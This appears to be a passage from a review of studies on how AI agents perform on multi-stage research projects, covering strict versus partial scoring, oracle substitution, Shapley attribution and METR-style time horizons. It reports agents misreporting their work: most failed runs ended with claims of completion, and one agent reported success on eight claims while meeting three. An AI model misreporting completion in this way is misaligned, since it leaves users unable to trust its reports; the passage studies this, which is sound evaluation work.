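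An agent completes a workflow if it scores at least 99.9 out of 100. The 0.1-point margin only allows for small variations when the evaluators average three passes by a language-model judge. In August 2026, the two best configurations each completed 20 of the 97 workflows (20.6%). GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex averaged 87.9, and xAI's Grok 4.6 in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code averaged 86.6.

Ten of the models ran in Claude Code, for a total of 970 runs, of which 849 failed. In 641 of the failed runs (75.5%), the agent's final message used completion language. The agent said that work was still in progress in only 13 of them. Final messages also used completion language in 90.1% of the successful runs. In total, about 750 runs ended with such a message, and about 109 of those had succeeded. An agent's report of completion therefore raises the estimated chance that a run succeeded from 12% to about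 15%.

Su and colleagues identified claims of completion by their wording, so some of these messages may also have mentioned unfinished work. They also ran each configuration only once per task. Still, someone who delegates a workflow to one of these agents has to inspect the files, because the final message is nearly useless as a check.

### Good engineering and rejected papers

In all of these tests, people had already chosen the question and much of the target. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a less structured task. It used the central research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas of language models, and the other asked for a way to detect changes in the data given to a model that works with tables. An agent worked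 on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then reviewed the result.

Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for GPU time. They searched the literature, fixed problems with their rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The reviewers liked the literature searches and thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable, but they gave the papers overall scores of 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6.

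Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes of failure in the logs:

- The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- They didn't respond creatively to problems with the research design. When AI reviewers criticised an experiment, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats.
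- They didn't backtrack effectively. The agent on the tabular-data project rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never fundamentally changed course in the 110 hours that remained.
- They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check it at any time.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the agents ignored rules about how long to explore before settling on an approach.

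A repeat of the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had most of the same problems. That agent did find real data, but it used its whole budget in just over two days, most of it before starting to scale up a promising approach.

Before the experiment, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak accept. Most were right that the papers would fall short, but nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

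Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. The team had to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. It also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. These limitations don't make a score of 1 out of 6 close to success, but the agents might have done better on a different pair of questions.

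Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a measured limitation is evidence about one model at one time, and that newer models have repeatedly overcome such limitations within months. They gave groups of agents a topic but no scientific ideas, and the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira have reviewed only part of the output so far, and found no major scientific error in that part. Agents may therefore be much better at some kinds of theoretical research than the two rejected papers suggest.

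### Lost ability or strict scoring

Outside the expert reviews, most of the gaps between parts and whole are differences between partial credit and strict success. Partial credit can never be lower than strict success on the same runs, so some gap is almost guaranteed.

In these benchmarks, the item scores and the overall verdict come from the same run, so if an early mistake damages later stages, their item scores are already lower. The drop from 87.9% to 20.6% in the workflow study therefore mainly reflects how the missed requirements are spread over the runs, and can't measure the damage from early mistakes.

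Even on short tasks, agents score much lower when a run must meet every requirement than when it gets partial credit. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 75 requests from researchers' ongoing projects, each for a single step such as fixing a failed script or adding a new table to a paper. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol met 92.7% of the requirements on average but met all of them in only 66.2% of runs. A typical task has about 16 requirements, and 47 of the model's 76 failed runs missed only one or two.

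The length of the checklist also affects the pass rate. When Lin and colleagues scored Kimi-K3's submissions on only the explicit deliverables and general professional standards, 69.8% of runs passed. When they scored the same submissions on requirements from the project's earlier decisions and existing files as well, 28.4% passed. Similarly, Kimi-K3 in Claude Code has almost the same average score in the workflow study (85.5) as in this one (85.3), but its strict success rates are 17.5% and 28.0%, respectively.

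The missed requirements can be important. In 65 of GPT-6.1-Sol's 76 failed runs, at least one of them concerned correctness. In one task, which was to repair a training program, two submissions got the program running again. One met all 20 requirements, but the other met only 16 because it had changed parts of the method that the project was supposed to follow. A researcher who used the second version would be training a different model from the one in the paper. In cases like this, the strict verdict is closer to what the researcher cares about than the 80% score is.

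The grading may be harsher in some fields than in others, though. In electrochemistry, one configuration in the workflow study averaged 94.9, yet no configuration completed any of the six tasks. In quantum chemistry, the best configuration completed 60% of tasks. The language-model judge identified shortfalls in 85% of failed electrochemistry submissions and 43% of failed quantum-chemistry submissions. Su and colleagues note that such contrasts partly reflect differences in the graders, so the lack of completed electrochemistry tasks may not mean that the field is harder.

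### What the three rules would have predicted

A forecaster needs to know how much lower strict scores are than partial scores, even though the reason for the gap is uninteresting. The next table applies the three combination rules to the best agent's stage scores in each study with suitable data. All figures are percentages.

| Study | Agent and date | Average | Weakest link | Product | Whole task |
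|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kon and colleagues | o3-mini, May 2025 | 19 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.5, September 2026 | 64 | 57 | 16 | 18 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-6-Astra, October 2026 | 65 | 53 | 27 | 14 |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-6.1-Sol, November 2026 | 82 | 73 | 56 | 66 |

The four components in Liu and colleagues are the accuracy of the data processing, results, figure and claims. The last row needs a different calculation because a typical request involves only about 2.9 of the seven research stages. GPT-6.1-Sol passes an average stage 82% of the time, and 0.82 raised to the power of 2.9 is about 0.56.

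The average and the weakest link are far too high in the first three rows and somewhat too high in the fourth. The product is the closest in the first three rows, although in the third it is nearly double the actual rate. In the fourth row, the weakest link is 7 points too high and the product is 10 points too low. The first row is based on about two successes, so its error is hard to interpret.

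The table supports the multiplicative rule less than it appears to. Only the last row, where the weakest-link rule predicts better, uses strict pass rates for both the stages and the whole. The other rows multiply average partial scores, which aren't probabilities of getting a stage right. Strict grading also requires every part to be correct, though Wu and colleagues allow some misses, so something like a product is built into the grading. The table does support using partial scores like these for a rough prediction: the strict completion rate should be much closer to their product than to their average.

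The same arithmetic accounts for a result that Li and colleagues cite from AstaBench, in which agents completed about 70% of the steps but at most 3% of the projects. With 8 to 17 independent requirements per project and a 70% success rate on each, agents would complete from 6% down to 0.2% of projects.

### Comparisons that escape the objection

To detect ability lost over a full run, a test has to compare the full-run score with scores on the separate stages. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes each of four repairs with probability 0.8. If the repairs are independent, it should complete all four 41% of the time. A rate of 10% would need a further explanation, which could be that earlier changes damaged the code or that the agent lost track of the goal.

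The best evidence that Peng and colleagues cite comes from software engineering. In the ChainSWE benchmark, agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. They fix 58.9% of the bugs when they start each one from a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when they have to build on their own earlier changes. The test for each bug is equally strict in both settings, so it can't explain the difference. Of the 663 later failures when agents built on their own changes, 318 were on bugs that the same agents had fixed when starting from correct code. On another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, agents score about 80% or more on separate milestones, but the best continuous run scores 38%.

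*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for research projects, testing agents on individual stages and on the full pipeline. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 could do the final statistical comparison as a separate task, but no agent passed it in the full pipeline. The drop could come from bad inputs as well as from weaker work on the later stage.

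The objection also doesn't apply to the expert reviews, but for a different reason. The reviewers rejected the papers over the choice of data, the reasoning and the lack of a new contribution, not for missing one item on a long checklist. But nobody had measured the agents' research judgement separately, so the rejections don't show that the agents had this ability and lost it when they had to combine it with others. They may have lacked it from the start, and component scores without a test of judgement would not have shown that.

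The consistency result from Liu and colleagues also holds up, because it compares correct and incorrect results on the same measure. The partial-to-strict gaps in the other studies, including the 20 completed workflows out of 97, can't show how much ability an agent loses in going from separate stages to the full project. They are still useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent's finished work.

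## Finding the bottleneck by replacing one stage with a correct answer

When an agent fails the last stage of a project, it may have done that stage badly, or it may have done it well on bad inputs. Researchers can separate these explanations by supplying correct inputs and checking whether the final result improves. This method is called oracle substitution, because the correct input comes from a source that the agent wouldn't normally have, such as an expert or a published paper. It has four steps:

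1. Run the whole project and record the final score.
2. Replace the output of one stage with a correct version.
3. Rerun every stage after it.
4. Compare the new final score with the old one, over enough runs to rule out luck.

The stage whose replacement raises the final score the most is the likely bottleneck.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues used an early form of the method on an image-captioning system. They had people simulate possible fixes to its components and measured how much the fixes would improve the output of the whole system. They note that errors can spread, grow or disappear as they pass through such a system, so it is hard to tell which component caused a bad caption.

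### Two bad stages

Suppose the duplicate-review project has three stages, in which the agent prepares the data, plans the experiment, and then runs and analyses it. The agent always leaves some test reviews in the training data, and its plan always omits the control with randomly deleted reviews. Given clean data and a sound plan, it reaches a supported conclusion 90% of the time.

| Data | Plan | Success rate |
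|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | Agent's own | 0 |
| Correct | Agent's own | 0 |
| Agent's own | Correct | 0 |
| Correct | Correct | 0.90 |

A developer who replaced one stage at a time would see no gain from either replacement, and might then spend months improving the analysis, which already works.

Real agents are less consistent, but the problem remains. If the agent gets the data right in 20% of runs and, independently, the plan right in 20%, its success rate is 0.04 with neither stage replaced, 0.18 with either one replaced, and 0.90 with both replaced. The first replacement adds 0.14 and the second adds 0.72, whichever stage the developer replaces first.

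The order of correction therefore determines which stage gets the credit. In the table, a developer who corrects the data first will credit the plan with the entire gain of 0.90, while one who corrects the plan first will credit the data. Neither order is more correct, so the natural solution is to average each stage's credit over both orders, which gives each stage 0.45.

This average is called the Shapley value. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, apply it to the parts of an AI agent:

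$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all replaceable parts, S is any group of them that leaves out part i, and v(S) is the success rate with the parts in S replaced. The bracket is the gain from replacing i after the parts in S. The fraction in front is the share of possible orders in which exactly those parts come before i. With two parts, both fractions are 1/2, so the data stage gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.45. The values for all the parts add up to the total gain.

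Yang and colleagues split an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. A small model, Llama3-8b-instruct, ran each module by default, and they substituted the model under test in all 16 combinations of modules, on tasks such as shopping, mathematics and robot control. They replaced a module's work with another model's instead of a correct answer, so they measured gains that a developer could get.

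Adding a component can also lower an agent's score. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, using a model with 8 billion parameters. On the HotpotQA question set, adding tool use raised accuracy by 0.177 on average, while adding planning lowered it by 0.029. On school mathematics problems, the agent scored 43% with its best three components and 24% with all five.

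Different combination rules can produce the same Shapley values. If correcting either the data or the plan were enough to reach 0.90, and correcting both added nothing, each stage would again get 0.45, even though the two stages would now be substitutes rather than both essential. The full table distinguishes these cases, so researchers should publish it along with the averages. But filling in the table takes a lot of computation when there are many stages, since six replaceable stages have 64 combinations, each of which needs several runs.

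In the example, the last stage uses both the data and the plan directly, but many pipelines are closer to a chain, in which each stage mostly uses the output of the one before. A correct output late in a chain makes earlier mistakes irrelevant, so it is enough to supply the correct output of each stage in turn, starting with the first, and see where the score jumps. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) does this for language models that answer technical questions. It compares a model's answers without help, with the relevant facts in the prompt, and with the correct conclusions in the prompt. A large gain from the facts means that recall was the bottleneck, and a further gain from the conclusions points to reasoning. Any remaining shortfall comes from composing the answer.

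### The fly pipeline

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (June 2026) applied oracle substitution to a real scientific analysis. The scientists use light to alter the activity of chosen neurons in fruit flies, and film the flies to see whether their walking changes. The analysis has seven stages:

1. Track each fly's body through the video.
2. Convert the tracks to a common coordinate system.
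3. Locate 21 points on each fly's body.
4. Compute features of its movement.
5. Classify when it is walking.
6. Divide each leg's motion into swing (off the ground) and stance (on the ground).
7. Test whether the light changed how long the legs stay in stance, for ten genetic lines of flies.

The score for the last stage is the share of the ten lines on which the agent gets every significance verdict right, and a pass requires all ten.

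Two agents each ran the whole pipeline three times with full instructions for every stage, and both failed the last stage every time. Body tracking seemed the most likely cause, because no agent ever passed it, even as a separate task, and the scores were below 0.05 on a scale where 1 is a pass. The researchers therefore put correct tracks into the agents' finished pipelines, then tried correct outputs from all six earlier stages. The table shows the average score for the last stage.

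| Inputs to the last stage | Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| All the agent's own work | 0.467 | 0.300 |
| Correct body tracking, the rest its own | 0.533 | 0.333 |
| Correct outputs from all six earlier stages | 0.933 | 0.833 |
| Last stage done as a separate task | 1.000 | 0.733 |

Correct tracking alone hardly helped. Over three runs of ten lines each, Claude Code gained two lines out of 30 and Codex gained one. With correct outputs from all six stages, Claude Code gained 14 and Codex gained 16.

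The scores in the top row are low, yet they still overstate how well the agents did. In twelve full runs, including six in which the agents got only the final goal, they detected just one of 48 real effects. With an average of four affected lines per run, an agent that reported no effect for every line would have scored about 0.6.

For Codex, bad inputs seem to explain the whole problem. Given correct inputs, the code from its full runs scored 0.833, compared with 0.733 for the code it wrote for the separate task, a difference well within the noise. Claude Code's full-run code, also given correct inputs, fell slightly short of the perfect score Claude Code got on the separate task. The researchers attribute this to weaknesses in the code for the last stage, but the whole shortfall was two lines in one run, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

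The researchers substituted correct answers at only two points, so they can't say where between those points the score jumps. Leg-motion segmentation is a good candidate, because both agents scored 0.3 or less on it even with correct tracking, and the pass mark was 1. But nobody tested the effect of replacing that stage alone with a correct answer.

The result also doesn't settle which combination rule applies. Correct tracking added 0.07, close to the 0.08 an additive rule would predict if the six stages contributed equally to Claude Code's total gain. The small gain also resembles the example with two bad stages, where an additive rule would be badly wrong. The better argument against an additive rule is that tracking was by far the worst stage, so under that rule correcting it should have added much more than an equal share.

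Some failures in the full runs had causes other than bad inputs. The researchers scored three stages (coordinate conversion, body points and the walking classifier) in ways that didn't depend on the agent's earlier output. The two agents passed these stages in 16 of 18 attempts when each stage was a separate task, but in 5 of 18 in the full runs.

This is partly because the agents submitted simpler solutions. Claude Code trained its body-point models for fewer passes over the data. Codex left out data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), which it had used every time in the separate task. The walking classifiers left out features that every submission for the separate walking task had computed. The agents also made basic format errors, even though they had the same instructions in both settings. Nearly half of the model files for body points and walking didn't follow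 the specified interface, so the researchers couldn't evaluate them.

This result is a problem for any rule that combines stagewise scores. The three rules treat component scores as fixed, but here the scores fell when the agents did the whole project. Even if all the inputs to a stage are correct, an agent may do that stage worse when it also has six others to do. The evidence comes from only one pipeline with three runs per agent, and both models are now several versions old.

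### Every stage with correct inputs

Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) gave agents correct inputs at every stage of a machine-learning project, using the stagewise runs described earlier. The project was to build a decoder that predicts movement from recordings of brain activity and still works in a new session when the set of recorded neurons has changed. The evaluators took ten required claims from the published paper, four about what the method must do and six about what the experiments must show.

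Three agents each did the project twice stagewise and twice end to end, and two language models judged every run. The table shows each agent's average over the four evaluations in each mode. Scores are out of 100 and claims are out of ten.

| Agent | End-to-end score | Stagewise score | Overall gain | Gain in execution | Claims met, end to end | Claims met, stagewise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
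| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.3 | 19.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 57.2 | 73.9 | 16.7 | 31.4 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Kimi Code, K3 | 59.5 | 71.7 | 12.2 | 18.9 | 3.3 | 6.3 |

All three agents scored higher stagewise in every evaluation. Claude Code and Kimi Code gained much more in running the experiments than they did overall. Most of that larger gain came from better results and more complete tests of the claims, and less from getting the code to run.

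Correct inputs may not account for the whole difference. The literature review helps check this because it is the first stage, so the agent starts it from the same research brief in both modes. Claude Code scored about 3 points higher on the review stagewise than end-to-end, and Kimi Code scored about 4 points lower, which suggests that the change of mode had little effect by itself. But Codex scored 13 points higher stagewise from the same brief. Its first end-to-end run took 18 minutes for the whole project, while its seven stagewise runs took 73 minutes in total, so some of its gain probably came from spending more time on each stage.

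A bigger problem is that the correct inputs also showed the agents what the judges would look for. In an end-to-end run, the agent wrote its own research claims, but the judges still scored it on the ten from the paper. In the stagewise execution run, it received those ten claims, their success criteria and a plan for testing each one. For example, one claim requires the decoder to keep at least 60% of its performance when only 20% of the recorded neurons remain. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran only end to end, tested a single level of 70%, so it couldn't meet the criterion. An agent with the paper's plan would have known which levels to test. The gain therefore reflects both sound earlier work and knowledge of the scoring criteria, and the experiment can't separate the two.

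### Few claims met, and little gained by trying again

Jiang and colleagues tested nine systems end to end. Some had added research workflows, which didn't reliably help. Each system had ten claims to meet in each of two runs, making 90 claims per run. Claude Opus 5, as judge, counted 14 met in the first run and 16 in the second. GPT-6 Astra, also judging, counted 5 and 9. No system met more than four of its ten claims in any evaluation.

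Of the 14 claims that Claude Opus 5 counted as met in the first run, 13 were about the method. Some of these are requirements that an agent can check directly in its code, such as giving the same output when the neurons are listed in a different order. The other was an experimental claim about the decoder's speed.

Repeated attempts rarely turned a failed claim into a successful one. The main claim was that the decoder beats every baseline on all three subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol made six attempts at it and raised the decoder's R² on one subject from 0.49 to 0.54 (1 is a perfect prediction), but never met the criterion. Three other systems' scores ended within 0.015 of where they started. Across the project, one system made 34 attempts without meeting the criterion for any claim, while GPT-6 Astra made 10 attempts and met the criteria for four.

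More attempts can't help much if the agent is making the wrong comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol chose its own baselines instead of the required ones, so a higher R² wouldn't have met the criterion. It reported success on eight claims but succeeded on only three, all within the first 16 minutes of the execution stage.

The evidence is limited to two papers, with two runs of each system on each paper. The other paper was about a very small model for forecasting time series. In the first run on it, the stagewise gains were 9.0, 33.5 and 33.4 points, with GPT-5.6 Sol replacing GPT-5.5 in Codex. Eight systems met 25 of 88 claims end to end, but one met all eleven of its claims and four met none. The systems varied so much that the average of about three claims each is a poor guide to what any particular agent will do.

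The judges are also a weakness. They rank the systems in nearly the same order but can disagree widely about a single run. For one end-to-end run by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 gave a score of 92.3 and GPT-6 Astra, judging its own work, gave 63.5. In the same evaluation, Claude Opus 5 gave full marks for completing all ten claims but counted only three as met, although full marks are supposed to require meeting the criterion. The direction of the stagewise gains is fairly convincing because it was the same in every evaluation, but their exact size is uncertain.

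### What else a correct input supplies

Giving an agent a correct plan can also give it a lot of information about the answer. *ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that search the academic literature and write a report. The benchmark has 200 questions, each based on a published paper, and checks each report against true/false statements about that paper. When given a plan written by experts, OpenAI's deep research agent improved its accuracy from 58.65% to 70.93%. Guo and colleagues conclude that planning is a dominant bottleneck.

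The other agents' results are less uniform. Perplexity and Grok gained about 11 points each and a smaller open system gained about 7, but Google's Gemini stayed at about 60%. The sample may also be small. With the expert plans, every agent that searched for the research papers found exactly 50%, 70% or 80% of them. Such round percentages would be unlikely if there were a hundred papers to find, but they are normal if there were only ten.

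The experts wrote each plan from the paper that the agent was supposed to reconstruct. For a question about using biochar, a charcoal-like material, to make concrete with lower emissions, the plan includes summarising measurements that show low density, adequate strength and controlled water absorption. The true/false statements cover crushing strength and water absorption, so the plan gives the agent both what to look for and roughly what it should find. The 12-point gain is good evidence that this information helps, but an agent that became better at planning from the question alone might gain much less.

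The same thing can happen in the duplicate-review project. A correct plan includes the control with randomly deleted reviews, so an agent that follows it doesn't have to realise the control is needed. If the score then rises, the developer may conclude that the agent needs a better planning template, when it actually lacked the judgement to see why a difference in accuracy might be misleading. That judgement would also have helped the agent interpret the results.

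A correct input may also be far better than anything the agent could produce. Perfect fly tracks show the most that better tracking could contribute, but an agent whose tracking improved from terrible to mediocre might gain nothing. Substituting a stronger model's work, as Yang and colleagues do, gives a more realistic estimate. Evaluators can also supply inputs of varying quality to see how good they must be before the final score improves.

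Scores sometimes fall when an agent is given correct inputs. Gemini's accuracy on questions based on review papers fell from 58% to 55% with the expert plans. On the time-series paper, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex met all eleven claims by itself but only nine with inputs derived from the paper. These drops could be due to chance, but an agent may also find someone else's plan harder to carry out than its own, especially if it would have taken a different, equally valid approach. In the fly pipeline, the researchers reran code that the agents had already written, so the agents could not adapt it to the better inputs.

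For open research questions, there may be no correct input to substitute. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved scientific problems, points out that other research benchmarks can grade against a reference only because a human has already done the work. In place of a reference, it uses a research direction and grading criteria from an earlier paper's author. An expert could write a plan for an open question, but nobody would know whether it was correct until someone carried it out. Substituting that plan would therefore measure how much the expert's advice helps, which is useful but doesn't locate the bottleneck in the same way.

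Unpublished papers, like the two that Kirgis and colleagues used, partly solve this problem. The human team has a finished plan that the agent can't have seen in training, so researchers could give the agent that plan and see whether reviewers still reject its paper. If the reviewers reject it, the agent's problems go beyond planning. If they accept it, the researchers still have to work out how much of the human team's judgement the plan contained.

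## How success falls as the number of steps grows

An agent gets through each stage of a project in many small steps, such as opening a file, writing a function or reading a log. Suppose the duplicate-review project takes n steps, any mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The chance of completing the project is then

$$P(n) = p^n$$

If a project has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the multiplicative rule gives a success rate of pⁿ. At p = 0.99, an agent completes 37% of its 100-step projects, and its success rate falls to 50% at 69 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99). At p = 0.999, it completes 90% of 100-step projects, and its success rate doesn't fall to 50% until 693 steps.

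Raising an agent's single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a test of single steps, but makes the longest project it has an even chance of completing ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a study of how well language models carry out long tasks. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on a benchmark of short tasks while still improving a lot at long ones.

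Dependent failures and repairs both change this arithmetic. A more basic problem is that p itself may change as the project gets longer.

### A constant hazard rate

It is hard to say how many steps a project has, so researchers usually measure its length in the time a person would need. Divide a task of t hours into n short pieces, each with a failure probability of λt/n. The chance of surviving all of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches a simple exponential as the pieces get smaller:

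$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Here λ is the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next short stretch of the task, divided by the length of that stretch in hours. T is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

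If the work has to succeed with probability q, the longest task suitable for an agent is T × ln q / ln 0.5, where T is the agent's half-life. The table applies this formula to an agent with a half-life of 40 hours, about one working week.

| Required success rate | Share of the half-life | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.015 | 35 minutes |
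| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 3.5 minutes |

### METR's time horizon

The best-known data on success and task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take 30 hours. The team timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each agent about eight times per task, and counted each run as a success or a failure. They then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

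$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can keep working. Agents usually finish a task that takes a human two hours in much less time.

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025. The 50% time horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 80% time horizons doubled at about the same rate but were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard rate predicts they would be about three times shorter.

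Recent figures are much higher and much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks had become too easy to show differences between the best models. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also less reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

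On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update based on a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

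### Ord's half-life, and why Ord gave it up

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate was enough to explain METR's results. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one parameter instead of two. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons (59 minutes and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) was somewhat larger than an exponential curve implies, but Ord considered the difference within the noise.

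Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents were not good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The model also implied that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

The people METR timed did far better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord compares the 20% with a prediction of 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%. He suggests that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of different ability.

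In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard generalisation of the exponential:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here, s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37.

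Different curves predict similar success rates near the 50% horizon but very different ones far from it. The next table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. In METR's curve, β is set so that the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
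| Constant hazard | 12.9 hours | 35 minutes | 6% |
| METR's curve | 8 hours | 12 minutes | 23% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 20% |

Ord cites an even larger disagreement between two curves fitted to METR's data. The 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. The two curves fit about equally well, so Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

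### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

The curve for a set of tasks can fall even if the hazard rate doesn't fall within any of them. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao worked it out in detail in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026).

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard rate is constant within every task. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. Its successes on long tasks are almost all on easy ones, so reading these numbers as a single survival curve makes the agent seem to become more reliable as it works. It would appear to have a 73% chance of surviving the first hour, an 80% chance of surviving the second after surviving the first, and a 96% chance of surviving the ninth after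 surviving eight.

On METR tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks and failed in every run on another third. Its success rate of about a half therefore mostly reflects a mix of tasks it reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails. It has close to an even chance on only some of them.

Zhao proves that tasks with constant hazard rates could by themselves produce METR's form of the curve whenever β is at most 1, which is equivalent to the 80% horizon being at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In Zhao's fits to ten leading models in METR's enlarged data set, nine meet this condition, and the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is nearly ten times its 80% horizon. A mixture of constant hazard rates can therefore produce the larger gap that seemed to count against constant hazard.

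The same curve could come from tasks whose hazard rate rises. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies a shared Weibull hazard and doesn't depend on task length. A fitted k of 0.6 for the whole collection then shows only that k within the tasks is at least 0.6, so it could also be 1 or 2.

### What repeated runs add

Running a one-hour task twice helps predict success on two-hour tasks because both runs face the same difficulty. In the example, both runs succeed 92% of the time if the task is easy and 25% of the time if it is hard, for an average of 58%. The agent also succeeds on 58% of single runs of two-hour tasks. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance that two one-hour runs both succeed equals the chance that one two-hour run of the same difficulty succeeds.

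More generally, if S(t) is the single-run success rate in Zhao's model, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

$$m_2(t) = S\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

If the hazard rate is constant, the curve shifts by a factor of 2. If k is 2, so that the hazard rate rises during a task, the factor is about 1.4, because making a task about 1.4 times longer doubles the total hazard. If k is 0.5, the factor is 4. A researcher can therefore estimate k by comparing the two curves.

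Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no evidence that hazard rates fall within tasks. For several leading models, the estimates suggested that hazard rates rise. GPT-5's estimated k was about 2.2 in the larger data set. In case runs launched together shared a fault, Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. In METR's original data, all five leading models then had confidence intervals for k entirely above 1. In the larger data set, this was true of three of the five that had enough runs.

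The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it seems. When Zhao restricted the larger data set to tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely above 1. The calculation also assumes that runs on the same task are independent and that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulties.

### The prefix assumption

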